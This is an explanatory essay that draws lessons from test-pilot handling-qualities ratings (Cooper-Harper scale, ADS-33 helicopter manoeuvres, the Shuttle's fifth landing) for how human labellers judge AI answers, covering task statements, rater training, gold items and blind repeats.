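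How strictly engineers should control a pilot's technique depends on the purpose of the test. Early in development, they want pilots to try different techniques, because differences in the ratings may reveal a fault. When they later verify a finished design, they want pilots to fly the task the same way, and Bailey and colleagues warn that a briefing alone usually doesn't achieve this. If a team standardises the technique too early, its pilots may agree closely in their ratings without any of them having triggered the aircraft's worst fault.

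### The Space Shuttle's fifth landing

In 1977, NASA tested how the Space Shuttle Orbiter handled at low speed by having pilots glide it to a landing. Bailey and colleagues recount that the first four landings, on a dry lakebed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, were uneventful and the Orbiter's flying qualities were generally quite good. On the fifth, the pilot aimed for a point about 5,000 feet past the threshold of a concrete runway.

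The pilot thought the Orbiter was going to overshoot this point and tried to correct. The nose began to oscillate seven seconds before touchdown, and the wings began to rock two seconds later. The elevons, the wing surfaces that control pitch and roll, were almost always moving as fast as their machinery allowed. The Orbiter touched down, bounced, rocked more violently, and came down in a series of skips and hops.

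The Orbiter had a fault that made such an oscillation likely. It pitched about a point ahead of the cockpit, so the pilot could not perceive any change in the flight path until almost a second after moving the stick. The delay matters little to a pilot with miles of lakebed to land on, but a pilot aiming for a particular spot is tempted to correct again before the first correction has had any visible effect.

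The five landings were not a controlled experiment, and the runway may not have been the only difference. NASA decided that redesigning the control system would cost too much. Instead, it made the stick less sensitive when an oscillation seemed likely, doubled the force needed to move it, and trained pilots extensively in a special aircraft. In March 1982, a strong crosswind made the Shuttle *Columbia* overshoot the turn onto its final approach. The pilot had to correct urgently close to the ground, and *Columbia* was also starting to oscillate as it touched down.

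### Standard manoeuvres for helicopters

If ratings depend on the task, engineers can compare aircraft only by giving them the same tasks. The US Army's Aeronautical Design Standard 33 (ADS-33), first published in 1987, set out 23 tasks for helicopters, called mission task elements, such as a hover, a landing, a sidestep and a slalom. Each has its own standards for desired and adequate performance. At least three pilots rate each manoeuvre on the Cooper-Harper scale, and the Army takes the arithmetic mean of their ratings. A mean of 3.5 or better is Level 1, and one of up to 6.5 is Level 2. To be Level 1 overall, a helicopter must achieve Level 1 in every manoeuvre relevant to its role, so a good rating for the hover cannot make up for a poor one for the slalom.

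Engineers had derived the standard's manoeuvres for cargo helicopters from tests of a single type, the twin-rotor CH-47D. In 2004 and 2005, a German and American team repeated them with a CH-53G, a German Army transport helicopter with one main rotor. Höfinger, Blanken and Strecker, in *Evaluation of Aeronautical Design Standard-33E Cargo Mission Requirements*, report ratings from five experienced test pilots on 13 manoeuvres, four of them with a four-tonne concrete block hanging underneath. Each pilot practised a manoeuvre until they could fly it repeatably, then flew at least three runs before rating it. These are the results they discuss in most detail:

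| Manoeuvre | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical climb and descent | Mean 3.4 | Hard to see any drift forwards or backwards |
| Sideways move to a new hover | 4 from four of the five pilots | Large sideways stick movements |
| Slalom, with gates further apart | Mean 4 | Stick movements up to the limit, heavy use of pedals |
| Turn in a hover | Mean 4.8 | Sluggish turning, so pilots had to anticipate the stop |
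| Pirouette (circling a point while facing it) | Mean 5.2 | Constant work on every control |

The CH-53G was just inside Level 1 for climbing and descending vertically but well into Level 2 for turning on the spot, so no single number describes how it handles.

Some of these ratings also depend on the test course. The pilots could not achieve the desired performance on the slalom with the gates at their original spacing, so the team moved the gates further apart. The rating of 4 is therefore for an easier slalom than the one in the standard. Several manoeuvres received Level 2 ratings mainly because the ground markings made it hard for pilots to judge their position. A pilot who works hard because of poor markings is right to report a high workload, but better markings might improve the rating without any change to the helicopter.

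The ratings for landing on a slope differed by up to five points. Höfinger and colleagues attribute the large differences mainly to the visual cues on the course and the pilots' different control strategies and backgrounds. Pilots can therefore fly even a published manoeuvre with numerical standards in different ways.

ADS-33 also has criteria that engineers calculate from the helicopter's measured responses, and these predicted that the CH-53G would roll too sluggishly. This fault clearly hampered the pilots in the slalom but not in the sideways manoeuvre, which was supposed to test rolling. Höfinger and colleagues could not tell whether the manoeuvre was too gentle to expose the fault or the slalom and the criteria were too strict for a cargo helicopter. They would have needed to know how briskly a cargo helicopter has to roll in service, and ratings cannot establish that.

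### Civil versions for new aircraft

The military has replaced ADS-33 with MIL-DTL-32742, according to *Novel Analysis Methods to Support the Handling Qualities Evaluation of Rotorcraft* (Musso, Vo and colleagues, 2024). Civil authorities have also become interested in the same approach because of air taxis and other electric aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. Older test methods may not suit these aircraft, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands.

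Guidance on how to approve such aircraft is still developing. In July 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, a circular that gives criteria for battery-powered aircraft with up to six passenger seats. The criteria set safety objectives, and each manufacturer proposes in detail how it will show that it meets them. In Europe, the standards body EUROCAE published its own list of flight-test manoeuvres in *ED-295* (2024).

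*An Approach to Fly-by-Wire Handling Qualities Testing* (Jones, Shubert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Army's manoeuvres for this purpose and reports trials of four of them in Canada, in a helicopter whose responses engineers can alter. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. The authority would weigh the civil manoeuvres with other evidence, including tests of the pilot's whole workload, rather than use them as pass-or-fail tests. The table compares some of the limits, with the desired standard first and the adequate standard second.

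| Limit | ADS-33 | Proposed civil version |
|---|---|---|
| Hover: time to stop over the mark | 5 s, 8 s | 5 s, 8 s |
| Sideways move: distance from the track | 10 ft, 20 ft | 5 ft, 10 ft |
| Sideways move: total time | 18 s, 22 s | None |
| Pirouette: time to complete the circle | 45 s, 60 s | 60 s, 80 s |
| Turn in a hover | 180° in 15 s, 20 s | 360° with one stop, in 50 s, 60 s |

The sideways move shows why task bandwidth needs both of its parts. The civil version demanded twice the precision of the Army's, yet Jones and colleagues found it "extremely mild". It had no time limit and a target speed of only 15 knots, compared with the Army's 35, so pilots could fly it in many ways. The team favoured keeping the first part of the move precise and making the final stop more urgent, as if the pilot had to avoid a boundary.

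Batteries limit how long these aircraft can fly, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to want easier tasks. EUROCAE has pilots hold the hover for 10 seconds, compared with 30 in the Army version and the proposed American one. Some have also suggested giving pilots more time to stop over the mark, but Jones and colleagues warn that this could leave faults undiscovered. They accept changes to a manoeuvre's size or layout to suit an aircraft, provided the required precision and aggressiveness stay the same.

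Engineers need to try a task to find out whether a change has made it harder, because the effect isn't always obvious. Pilots in the study approached the hover point at 6 and at 10 knots. With one type of control system, which sets the aircraft's speed over the ground according to how far the pilot moves the stick, the faster approach took less work.

### Should pilots rate the simulator or the real flight?

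Most tests leave out something that matters in service. A simulator may not move, and a test flight may take place in calm weather. Pilots could rate only what they have just flown, or they could use their experience to predict how the aircraft would handle in service.

Bailey and colleagues favor rating only what was flown, writing that "the best extrapolation is no extrapolation". Each pilot imagines a different situation, so predictions make ratings differ in ways that engineers cannot control. The pilot who gave a 10 to a wobbling but controllable aircraft is an example. Another pilot in the same experiment said that a pilot may fly a bad aircraft accurately but still rate it poorly, knowing that it would be awful in turbulence. An engineer who didn't hear this comment might wonder why an accurate approach had received such a poor rating.

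Harper and Cooper saw the difficulty but asked who would make the prediction if the pilot didn't, and with what credentials. They proposed that engineers deal with most of the simulator's defects, such as missing motion or a delayed picture, because a pilot can't easily tell how much difference these make. But when the simulated task leaves out part of the real one, Harper and Cooper would rather rely on a pilot who has done the real task.

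A pilot can reconcile the two positions by rating the task as flown and giving a prediction separately in the comments. Engineers then get ratings they can compare, and they also get the pilot's warning about turbulence if they read the comments.

### Should standards loosen in turbulence?

Regulators generally accept worse handling in a storm than in calm air, which seems fair. Bailey and colleagues describe an FAA scheme from 1998 in which the required handling depends on the turbulence, the part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft is built for) and the likelihood of any failure. In normal flight without an improbable failure, handling must be satisfactory in light turbulence, adequate in moderate turbulence and only controllable in severe turbulence. The FAA ignores combinations of these conditions expected less than once in a billion flight hours. The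 main argument for such schemes is cost, because an aircraft that handled perfectly in every rare combination of failure and weather would need a very large number of backup systems.

Cooper and Harper wanted pilots to leave the probability of an event out of their ratings wherever possible. The FAA's scheme is compatible with this because pilots can rate what they experienced, even if the result is a 6, and the authority can then decide that a 6 is good enough for weather that bad.

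Engineers can also loosen the performance standards, for example by enlarging the touchdown zone on a gusty day. Some programmes have used relaxed standards for unlikely emergencies. This is riskier because it changes what the rating means. A 3 in gusts would describe a less precise landing than a 3 in calm air, even though the runway is the same size. If the zone stays the same and the authority accepts a worse rating, everyone can see how much the turbulence worsened the handling.

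Errors can fairly be excluded from a rating when their cause has nothing to do with the aircraft's handling. Under an unpublished refuelling standard for the F-35 fighter, for example, evaluators should ignore brief errors caused by basket movement the pilot could not control.

Bad conditions can also be a reason for stricter requirements. ADS-33's calculated criteria become more demanding when visibility is poor or when the pilot has other duties. The CH-53G's pitch response in a hover was Level 1 for a pilot with a clear view and nothing else to do, but the same response was Level 2 for a pilot with a poor view or divided attention. Such a pilot has less attention to spare for the helicopter's faults. A pilot also needs good handling more in a storm than in calm air, though regulators may still have to accept worse handling in rare storms.

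### When people prefer AI help that doesn't help

A labeller who reads an answer to a stranger's request is rather like the pilot who makes a gentle sidestep. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a script to remove duplicate customers from a database. The labeller sees tidy code with a clear explanation and prefers it to a messier alternative. Someone who ran the script might discover that it deletes different customers who share a name, but the labeller did nothing that would expose this fault.

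Programming studies are useful here because researchers can measure whether AI help worked. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers work on coding tasks for a fixed time. Some had no AI help, while others had one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers measured how many tasks people finished and how quickly. They also recorded how often people accepted the suggested code or copied it from the chat, as signs of preference.

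Models that did better on standard coding tests generally made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to their scores. But the models whose code programmers accepted most often were not reliably the ones that helped them most. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and the programmer may delete the code a minute later. The study covered only seven models, too few to measure the relationship precisely, and all of them are now old. It still shows that people can favour output that doesn't improve their results, even when they are using an AI system for a real task.

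METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap between people's estimates and their measured performance. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks with AI actually took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

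Unlike labellers, these developers knew what the code was for, had all their usual tools, and had to live with the results. Even so, a realistic task was not enough to make their judgments accurate. One reason may be that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way. By contrast, test engineers are advised to tell pilots their measured performance after each run, before the pilots settle on a rating.

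The developers may have been reporting effort as well as speed. Most of them went on using the AI tool after the study, and METR suggested that some found the work easier or more pleasant with it. A pilot would report this as lower workload with worse performance. Someone asked only whether the AI helped has to combine the two into one answer, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and published preliminary results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first study now appeared to finish tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both margins of error included zero.

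METR considered even these figures unreliable because 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the study would have underestimated its benefit. As with the CH-53G's slalom, the result depended partly on which tasks people were able or willing to do.

### What to tell a labeller

A full task statement would give a labeller the information that a test pilot gets from the required operation and the performance standards. Suppose the request is "Summarise this lease", with a 30-page document attached. A law student and a tenant about to sign would need very different summaries, and a labeller who sees only the request has to guess which of them is asking. A statement might look like this:

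| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| User | A tenant with no legal training |
| Purpose | To decide whether to sign a two-year lease |
| Stakes | Several thousand pounds, and no right to withdraw after signing |
| Tools | The labeller has the whole lease and can look up housing law; the tenant has the lease and the answer |
| Time | The labeller has 30 minutes; the tenant has five minutes to read the answer and must decide today |
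| Desired | Every term that could cost the tenant money is present and correct, with clause numbers, and the tenant can follow it in one reading |
| Adequate | The rent, deposit and rules for leaving early are correct, and no mistake would change the decision, but the tenant may need to reread it or check the lease |

The user and purpose determine what the summary should contain, and the stakes determine which mistakes matter. A summary could still be adequate if it got the landlord's middle name wrong, but not if it gave the wrong notice period. The last two rows work like the two columns of limits for an offset landing.

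The time given to the labeller matters as much as the time given to the tenant. A labeller with two minutes can judge the layout and tone but can't check 30 pages, so the label would be weak evidence of accuracy. Experts spent an hour or more on each GDPval comparison, which allowed something closer to a full task, but that would be very expensive for the hundreds of thousands of comparisons developers may want for training.

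Bailey and colleagues say that performance standards should be relevant to the real mission, depend on things the pilot can control, be observable by the pilot, and be demanding enough to stress the aircraft. The same four requirements would rule out some bad standards for labellers. "The answer is accurate" is relevant, but a labeller without the lease can't observe whether it is met. "The tenant makes a good decision" depends on much that the chatbot can't control. If the lease has nothing unusual in it, almost any summary will do well, so the comparison won't separate a careful model from a careless one.

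One objection is that the model never received the statement. If the user wrote only "Summarise this lease", a labeller who knows about the tenant's deadline may mark the model down for not taking it into account. The developer can make the test fair by putting the missing facts into the request, so that the model and the labeller work on the same task. Alternatively, the developer can keep the vague request and make it part of the desired standard that the answer either includes a question about who the summary is for or serves several likely readers. These are different tasks, so their labels shouldn't be pooled.

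Another difficulty is deciding who should write the statement. The person who made the request knows its purpose best, but is often anonymous and unavailable. If the developer invents a purpose, labellers may agree much more, but only because the developer has ruled out the other interpretations. A model trained on those labels could then learn to treat everyone who asks about a lease as an anxious tenant. Developers could reduce this risk by writing several statements for the same request and collecting separate labels for each, much as the Army rates a helicopter on several manoeuvres. This would require several times as many labels, and nobody has tested whether the improvement would justify the extra labelling.

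## What do rater training and blind repeats achieve?

Training with scored examples teaches raters to apply their trainers' standard. Blind repeats, in which raters unknowingly judge the same item twice, show how consistent their judgments are. Engineers who test aircraft recommend repeats as part of a longer procedure based mostly on experience and very little on controlled tests. AI developers often screen their labellers and mix in questions with known answers, but they seem to use repeats much less. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, people learned to follow a rule for comparing items, but some stopped following it when the task changed.

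### Preparing the pilots

Bailey and colleagues recommend that engineers first ask an experienced pilot to try out the briefing, the tasks, the performance standards and the planned configurations in flights that don't count towards the results. The pilot may find, for example, that the touchdown zone is so large that every aircraft meets the desired standard. The engineers also learn from these early flights how to interpret what pilots tell them. Harper and Cooper advise working with one or a few pilots until the engineer can explain their comments and ratings, and then bringing in more pilots to test the explanation.

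The pilot who tried out the test then takes no part in the formal ratings. Bailey and colleagues give no reason for this rule, but an obvious one is that this pilot has seen the configurations and helped to set the standards, so their ratings could not independently check either.

Pilots who give ratings should be representative of the people who will fly the aircraft, and should have experience of the required operation. When nobody has such experience, as with re-entry before the first space flights, the pilots study the planned mission in detail. US military guidance for fixed-wing aircraft recommends three to six test pilots for each test condition, all of whom know the scale and have experience in that class of aircraft.

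Test pilots are more skilled than many of the pilots they represent, so engineers sometimes ask them to judge the aircraft on behalf of the least skilled operational pilot. Cooper and Harper treated this practice as an exception and preferred to recruit pilots of different skill levels. Their caution makes sense, because a pilot who imagines somebody else at the controls is predicting that person's rating.

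Every pilot then gets the same briefing on the definitions, the task and the standards, from the same engineers, so that the meaning of "tolerable workload" doesn't vary with the speaker. Pilots who know the scale less well get more training. Newcomers tend to blame themselves for an aircraft's faults, so they also have to learn that they are observers. Compensation is hard to grasp from a definition, so Bailey and colleagues recommend teaching it through practice at the controls.

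Before their ratings count, pilots practise on good, bad and middling aircraft, so that those who have flown only one or two types don't judge everything against those types. Practice also gives pilots time to get over what Harper and Cooper call the "trauma" of making the scale's decisions and then worrying about whether they made them consistently. Bailey and colleagues also suggest including clearly good and clearly bad configurations throughout the test, to remind pilots of the range.

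Pilots see the whole range of quality in the practice aircraft, but decide for themselves how to rate each one. Neither source suggests telling them the correct ratings.

### Rating blind

During the test, pilots don't know the engineering details of the configuration they are flying. An aircraft with high pitch damping can still oscillate when a pilot flies it, but a pilot who has been told that the damping is high may blame their own technique and understate the problem. Harper and Cooper report that, for this reason, many experienced evaluation pilots object strongly to being told such details.

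The pilots keep the normal displays and any other information they need to fly. They may discuss the tasks with one another, but not their ratings, and they don't attend another pilot's debriefing until they finish their own evaluations. The engineers then reveal the details of each configuration and discuss the results, and the pilots may fly some configurations again to explore them.

Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that some people oppose blind evaluation, and it can hurt pilots' morale. Pilots are used to finding out at once how well they have flown. In a blind test, they may suspect that the engineer already knows the answers and is testing them. Harper and Cooper recommend encouraging pilots periodically, and Bailey and colleagues would reassure them that their evaluations are not "in left field". This reassurance could undo some of the blinding. A pilot who hears that a harsh rating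 was reasonable may infer that other pilots were harsh too, and one who hears nothing may soften the next rating.

### Why engineers value comments above the number

Pilots comment during each evaluation, then give their rating before flying the next configuration, so that they don't confuse one with another. Harper and Cooper recommend recording the comments on tape. The pilot works through a comment card, a list of topics that pilots and engineers drew up together and refined in practice. The pilot should address every topic each time. Otherwise, an engineer who finds no remark about stick forces can't tell whether they were fine or the pilot forgot to mention them.

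Harper and Cooper ask pilots to use plain language and avoid terms such as "damping" and "frequency", which engineers use to describe how an aircraft flies without a pilot's corrections. Bailey and colleagues add that pilots should describe what happened without trying to engineer a solution on the spot.

Harper and Cooper call pilots' comments the "backbone" of the experiment. From a rating of 5, an engineer can learn that the aircraft needs improvement, but not what to change. If the pilot says the aircraft was slow to start rolling and then rolled too far, the engineer can look for a delay in the controls.

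Comments also help check the rating, because they can show whether the pilot objected to something that matters for the mission, to a flaw in the experiment such as a flickering display, or to a task the pilot had misunderstood. The pilot might give a 5 in all three cases, but only in the first is the rating about the aircraft. Bailey and colleagues have found that pilots say little about good aircraft and a lot about bad ones, so an engineer who receives a rating of 2 with a long list of complaints has reason to ask about it.

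### How many runs, repeats and pilots?

In a typical evaluation, the pilot flies one practice run and two runs for the record. If the two runs differ, perhaps because one landing was smooth and the other began to oscillate, the pilot can ask for a third as a "tie-breaker". Harper and Cooper would let the pilot decide how many runs to fly, and the pilot should continue until another run seems unlikely to change the rating.

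The extra run helps the pilot decide on a rating. A blind repeat later in the test shows whether the pilot would give the same rating again. It can also reveal learning, since a pilot who gives an aircraft a 6 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon may have learned to cope with its faults.

The two sources give different figures for the number of repeats. Harper and Cooper's rule of thumb is to increase the number of evaluations by a third to a half. In 2009, Bailey and colleagues wrote that engineers typically repeat 10 to 20 per cent of the planned evaluations. For a test with 20 configurations, Harper and Cooper's rule would add 7 to 10 repeats, compared with 2 to 4 under the practice Bailey and colleagues describe.

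Neither recommendation comes from a calculation, and Harper and Cooper say there is no precise answer. A few repeats may be enough to check that a pilot usually stays within a point of the same rating. Engineers need many more to find out whether consistency varies between kinds of aircraft. Each repeat also takes time they could spend on another pilot.

Bailey and colleagues say that engineers often choose the most "interesting" configurations to repeat, which is sensible if they want to understand those aircraft better. But if these are borderline cases, where ratings are least stable, the repeats will make the pilots look less consistent than they were over the whole test.

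Harper and Cooper report that Kidd and Bull (1963) compared a few pilots who made longer evaluations with a larger group who made shorter ones. Both groups' ratings centred on the same values, but the larger group's comments were less consistent and less meaningful. Harper and Cooper therefore favour starting with a few pilots and giving them plenty of time.

They give no figures for the experiment, so it is hard to judge how closely the ratings matched. The result also concerns the average rating, not the spread. A small group may get the average right and give excellent comments, yet miss an objection that many pilots would share. If one pilot in five would find a certain fault intolerable, a group of three has about an even chance of including no such pilot (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). With 20 pilots, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

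Bailey and colleagues accept that most programmes can't afford enough pilots for statistical significance. They quote advice that engineers who insist on it should "measure big differences".

Kidd and Bull's experimental comparison is the only one that either source describes for these steps. The case for the tryout pilot, the shared briefing, blind evaluation and the comment card rests on decades of practice. The reasons for them are specific and mostly convincing, but engineers who always use the whole procedure can't learn from experience which steps they could leave out or how much each one improves the ratings.

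### Training people to grade pilots

Researchers have tested rater training more directly on the instructors and examiners who grade airline pilots. These raters judge a person's performance, usually by watching it, whereas an evaluation pilot judges an aircraft while flying it. The airline also has a standard that it wants every examiner to apply.

In *CRM Assessment*, Baker (2002) reviewed research on rater training for NASA. CRM stands for crew resource management, the skills that pilots use to communicate, share work and make decisions. Baker found that frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard, was the most effective single method. Trainees learn what different levels of performance look like, grade recorded examples, and compare their grades with experts' grades.

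Baker proposed a course that combines this with practice in observation. Trainees would grade recordings of at least one excellent, one average and one poor crew, and would see the experts' grades and reasons. In Baker's example, a panel on the front edge of the wing fails to retract as the aircraft climbs in icing conditions. The experts noted that the captain suggested waiting until the aircraft was on its assigned heading before dealing with the panel. The captain then went through the checklist while the first officer flew and talked to air traffic control. A trainee who overlooked these actions would learn what to watch for and how much it should count.

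Trainers can instead warn people about common rating errors, such as leniency or letting one good impression influence every grade. This seems less effective. Stamovlis, in a psychology thesis at Virginia Tech, cites earlier studies in which frame-of-reference training improved accuracy more and warnings introduced new biases. For instance, a rater warned about leniency might mark down an excellent crew.

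Baker recommended the combined course for the whole airline industry because its components had improved accuracy in earlier research. Baker acknowledged having only indirect evidence that the course would keep standards the same from one class of trainees to the next.

A later experiment supports this kind of combination. In *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, Xie had 29 flight instructors at Purdue University grade student pilots in scripted videos. Some of the instructors then attended a workshop that included frame-of-reference training, practice in observation, and an explanation of the qualities they were to grade. Afterwards, they agreed significantly more with one another and with the reference grades. Because the experiment had a control group, this is good evidence that the workshop worked, but it doesn't show which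 part of the workshop was responsible.

Results from airlines are less encouraging. Holt, Hansberger and Boehm-Davis (2002), in *Improving Rater Calibration and Performance in Aviation*, developed five measures of agreement and a standard way of using them to train instructors at a commercial airline. They followed two of its fleets for three years. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014), in *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, cite this study as showing that agreement improved little even after three years of training.

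The 92 airline pilots in *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings* also disagreed considerably when they graded videos of poor, average and good performances, even though they used the same standard form.

Roth and colleagues wanted to know why trained people still disagree. They asked 18 pilots from one airline, all of whom had practised with its grading system, to grade a captain in a recorded simulator session. The pilots worked in pairs and explained their reasoning aloud. In the recording, a crew short of fuel can't see the runway and has to abandon its approach. The captain proposes another attempt at the same airport. The first officer, worried about the weather and a headwind, would rather leave for the alternative airport at once.

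The pairs gave the captain quite different grades, and Roth and colleagues judged that they had good reasons for them. For example, one pair might credit the captain for discussing the options, while another might object that the crew shouldn't have been discussing them while still climbing through the first 1,000 feet. Roth and colleagues suggest that high agreement may never be achievable for work this complex, and that airlines could use the differences as training material. But the differences matter more to the captain, because a pilot at this airline who gets the lowest grade in even one category has to repeat the assessment, and can lose their job if they keep failing.

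Frame-of-reference training is therefore most useful when somebody is entitled to set the standard. An airline can decide that crews must not discuss their options below 1,000 feet, and train its examiners to mark accordingly. But an engineer who taught evaluation pilots the "right" rating for a new aircraft would defeat the purpose of the test, which is to find out how the pilots themselves rate it.

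### Selecting and checking AI labellers

AI developers already use several of the same steps. Many screen their labellers first, as OpenAI did in 2022. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label text with AI help, took its screening questions from items on which earlier annotators had nearly all agreed. For one collection of texts, 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had given the same answer to each question. Such questions identify candidates who have misunderstood the task, but they can't show how a candidate will judge items on which people disagree.

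In 2022, Anthropic's researchers chose labellers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than for agreement, though they banned a few whose data was very poor. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) presents this as a sign that the researchers wanted labellers to supply their own evidence, not just extend the researchers' judgment to more examples. Engineers similarly choose evaluation pilots for their experience of the operation.

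Gold items, which have known answers, let a developer check annotators throughout a project. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists them among the established ways to monitor annotators, along with expert review and measures of agreement. They are good at detecting inattention, but attentive people can still disagree. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated how similar the two AI answers in each pair were. Some pairs consisted of the same answer twice, and the annotators gave these the top mark in 46 of 48 judgments. On ordinary pairs, however, two annotators' ratings of overall similarity differed by more than one point on a five-point scale in about 22 per cent of comparisons.

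In the same study's blind repeats, each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two answers in reverse order. In 16 of the 24 repeats the annotator gave the same rating for overall similarity, and in the other eight the rating changed by one point. The annotators were more consistent with themselves than with one another, as test pilots usually are. However, there were few repeats, and because they came in the same session, some annotators may have remembered their first ratings. Quality may also be harder to judge consistently than similarity.

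Blinding is common in comparisons between models. In a small check for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared answers in random order without knowing which came from the newly trained model. Some projects also need to hide a model's suggested labels. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 per cent of the time. When they later labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50 per cent longer. The model's labels therefore seem to have saved time without influencing the annotators much, though two annotators are too few to be sure.

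Some projects, including GDPval and HelpSteer2-Preference, have had labellers give written reasons for their judgments. These reasons can serve some of the same purposes as a pilot's comments, but a developer with thousands of labellers can seldom ask one of them what they meant.

A few teams follow something close to the whole aviation procedure. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, recommends that experts label independently before any discussion. They begin with a practice batch that deliberately includes many difficult cases, which shows where the guidelines are unclear. If two experts still can't agree, a neutral one decides, so that the result doesn't depend on who argues longest. This differs from how pilots settle a discrepancy, because a third run gives the same pilot more evidence about the aircraft, while the neutral expert adds another opinion about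 the same evidence. Like the pilots' procedure, the workflow comes from what the team found effective in practice.

AI developers appear to omit blind repeats more often than any other step, though nobody seems to have counted how many projects use them. In their 2026 position paper, Ghafouri and colleagues call for developers to include repeated items in preference datasets. They would also reword some items and vary the order of the answers, because a genuine preference should stay the same despite these changes.

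Repeats can influence what a developer does with the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences, which were 291 of its 821 judgments, because people had reversed slight preferences more often when asked again. With so few repeats, however, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the strength of a preference made no difference to consistency. The decision may well have been right, but the evidence for it was weak.

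### Does training labellers work?

Researchers sometimes measure labellers before and after training. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven trained annotators coded AI conversations for 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded independently again. Both rounds were compared with the judgments of three experts. This is close to frame-of-reference training, but there was no comparison group that skipped the workshop, so the annotators might have improved through practice alone. A before-and-after test also needs new items in the second round, because annotators can remember what they decided about the old ones in the workshop.

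Better labels should produce a better reward model, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a test of this. The same annotators labelled three sets of comparisons under different conditions. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had guidelines and a language model's notes on each request, including how controversial it was and what a good answer should be like. For the third, they could also use search engines and other AI models. All three sets of labels improved an existing reward model. The gain was 1.1 points for the second set and 3.2 points for the third.

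The sets were not quite equivalent. Before the experiment, reward models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the guidelines and notes could be smaller than it looks. The benefit of the full procedure is too large for this difference to explain. Labellers may have gained more from being able to check an answer than from instructions on how to judge it.

The most careful test of training itself used simple games. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of ten. They taught one group to prefer the path that had earned more points so far, and another to prefer the path that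 had wasted less of the score still available. They taught the third group no rule.

The two rules can rank the same paths differently. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, so its score is −1. Another makes three moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing, so its score is −3. The first rule ranks the coin collector higher, but the second ranks it lower because it now has further to go to reach the 50 points.

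Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than the untrained group. In a second experiment, new participants trained on the same game but judged paths in a different one, with a spaceship and a new scoring system. Those who had learned to count points earned still followed their rule better than untrained people, but those who had learned to look for wasted points did not. The latter group also reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and the researchers suspect that learning a hard rule and then a new game had tired them out.

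Following a rule more closely didn't always make the labels more useful. When the researchers trained an algorithm on the labels from the first experiment, labels based on wasted points led to near-perfect play more often than untrained people's labels did. Labels based on points earned gave comparatively poor results. A developer could therefore train labellers successfully, see agreement rise, and end up with a worse model because the rule was bad.

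Chatbot answers are harder to judge than these paths. The researchers could calculate which path each rule favoured, but there is no such calculation for choosing the better of two condolence letters. Labellers also meet many kinds of request in one day, so the failure to carry a difficult rule over to a second game is worrying, even though each group had only ten people.

### What 150 repeats can show

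Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and the developer secretly shows 150 of the pairs again to the labeller who first judged them. The labellers make the same choice in 120 of the 150 repeats, so self-agreement is 80 per cent. Two different labellers agree on 73 per cent of similar pairs.

To compare these figures, let *p* be the probability that one labeller picks answer A from a particular pair, and *q* the probability that another labeller does. If each judgment is independent, the first labeller will make the same choice twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the second with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The two labellers will agree with each other with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Subtracting this from the average of the two self-agreement rates leaves

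(*p* − *q*)²

The gap is zero if both labellers have the same tendencies and grows as their tendencies diverge. On average, therefore, labellers can't agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves.

In the example, labellers disagree with one another 27 per cent of the time, but they would disagree with themselves 20 per cent of the time on blind repeats. Lasting differences between people account for only the other 7 points, so about three quarters of the disagreement would remain even if every labeller had the same tastes and standards. The table shows how this conclusion would change if the repeats gave different results but agreement between labellers stayed at 73 per cent.

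| Self-agreement | Disagreement due to inconsistency | Disagreement due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27 points | 0 points |
| 80% | 20 points | 7 points |
| 86% | 14 points | 13 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 22 points |

With 150 repeats, the developer can't be sure which row is correct. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 120 matches out of 150 runs from about 73 to 86 per cent, so lasting differences might account for anywhere from none to nearly half of the disagreement. Narrowing the margin to 3 points either way would take about 680 repeats. If five labellers did 30 of the 150 repeats each, the margin for each person would be wider, at about 14 points either way.

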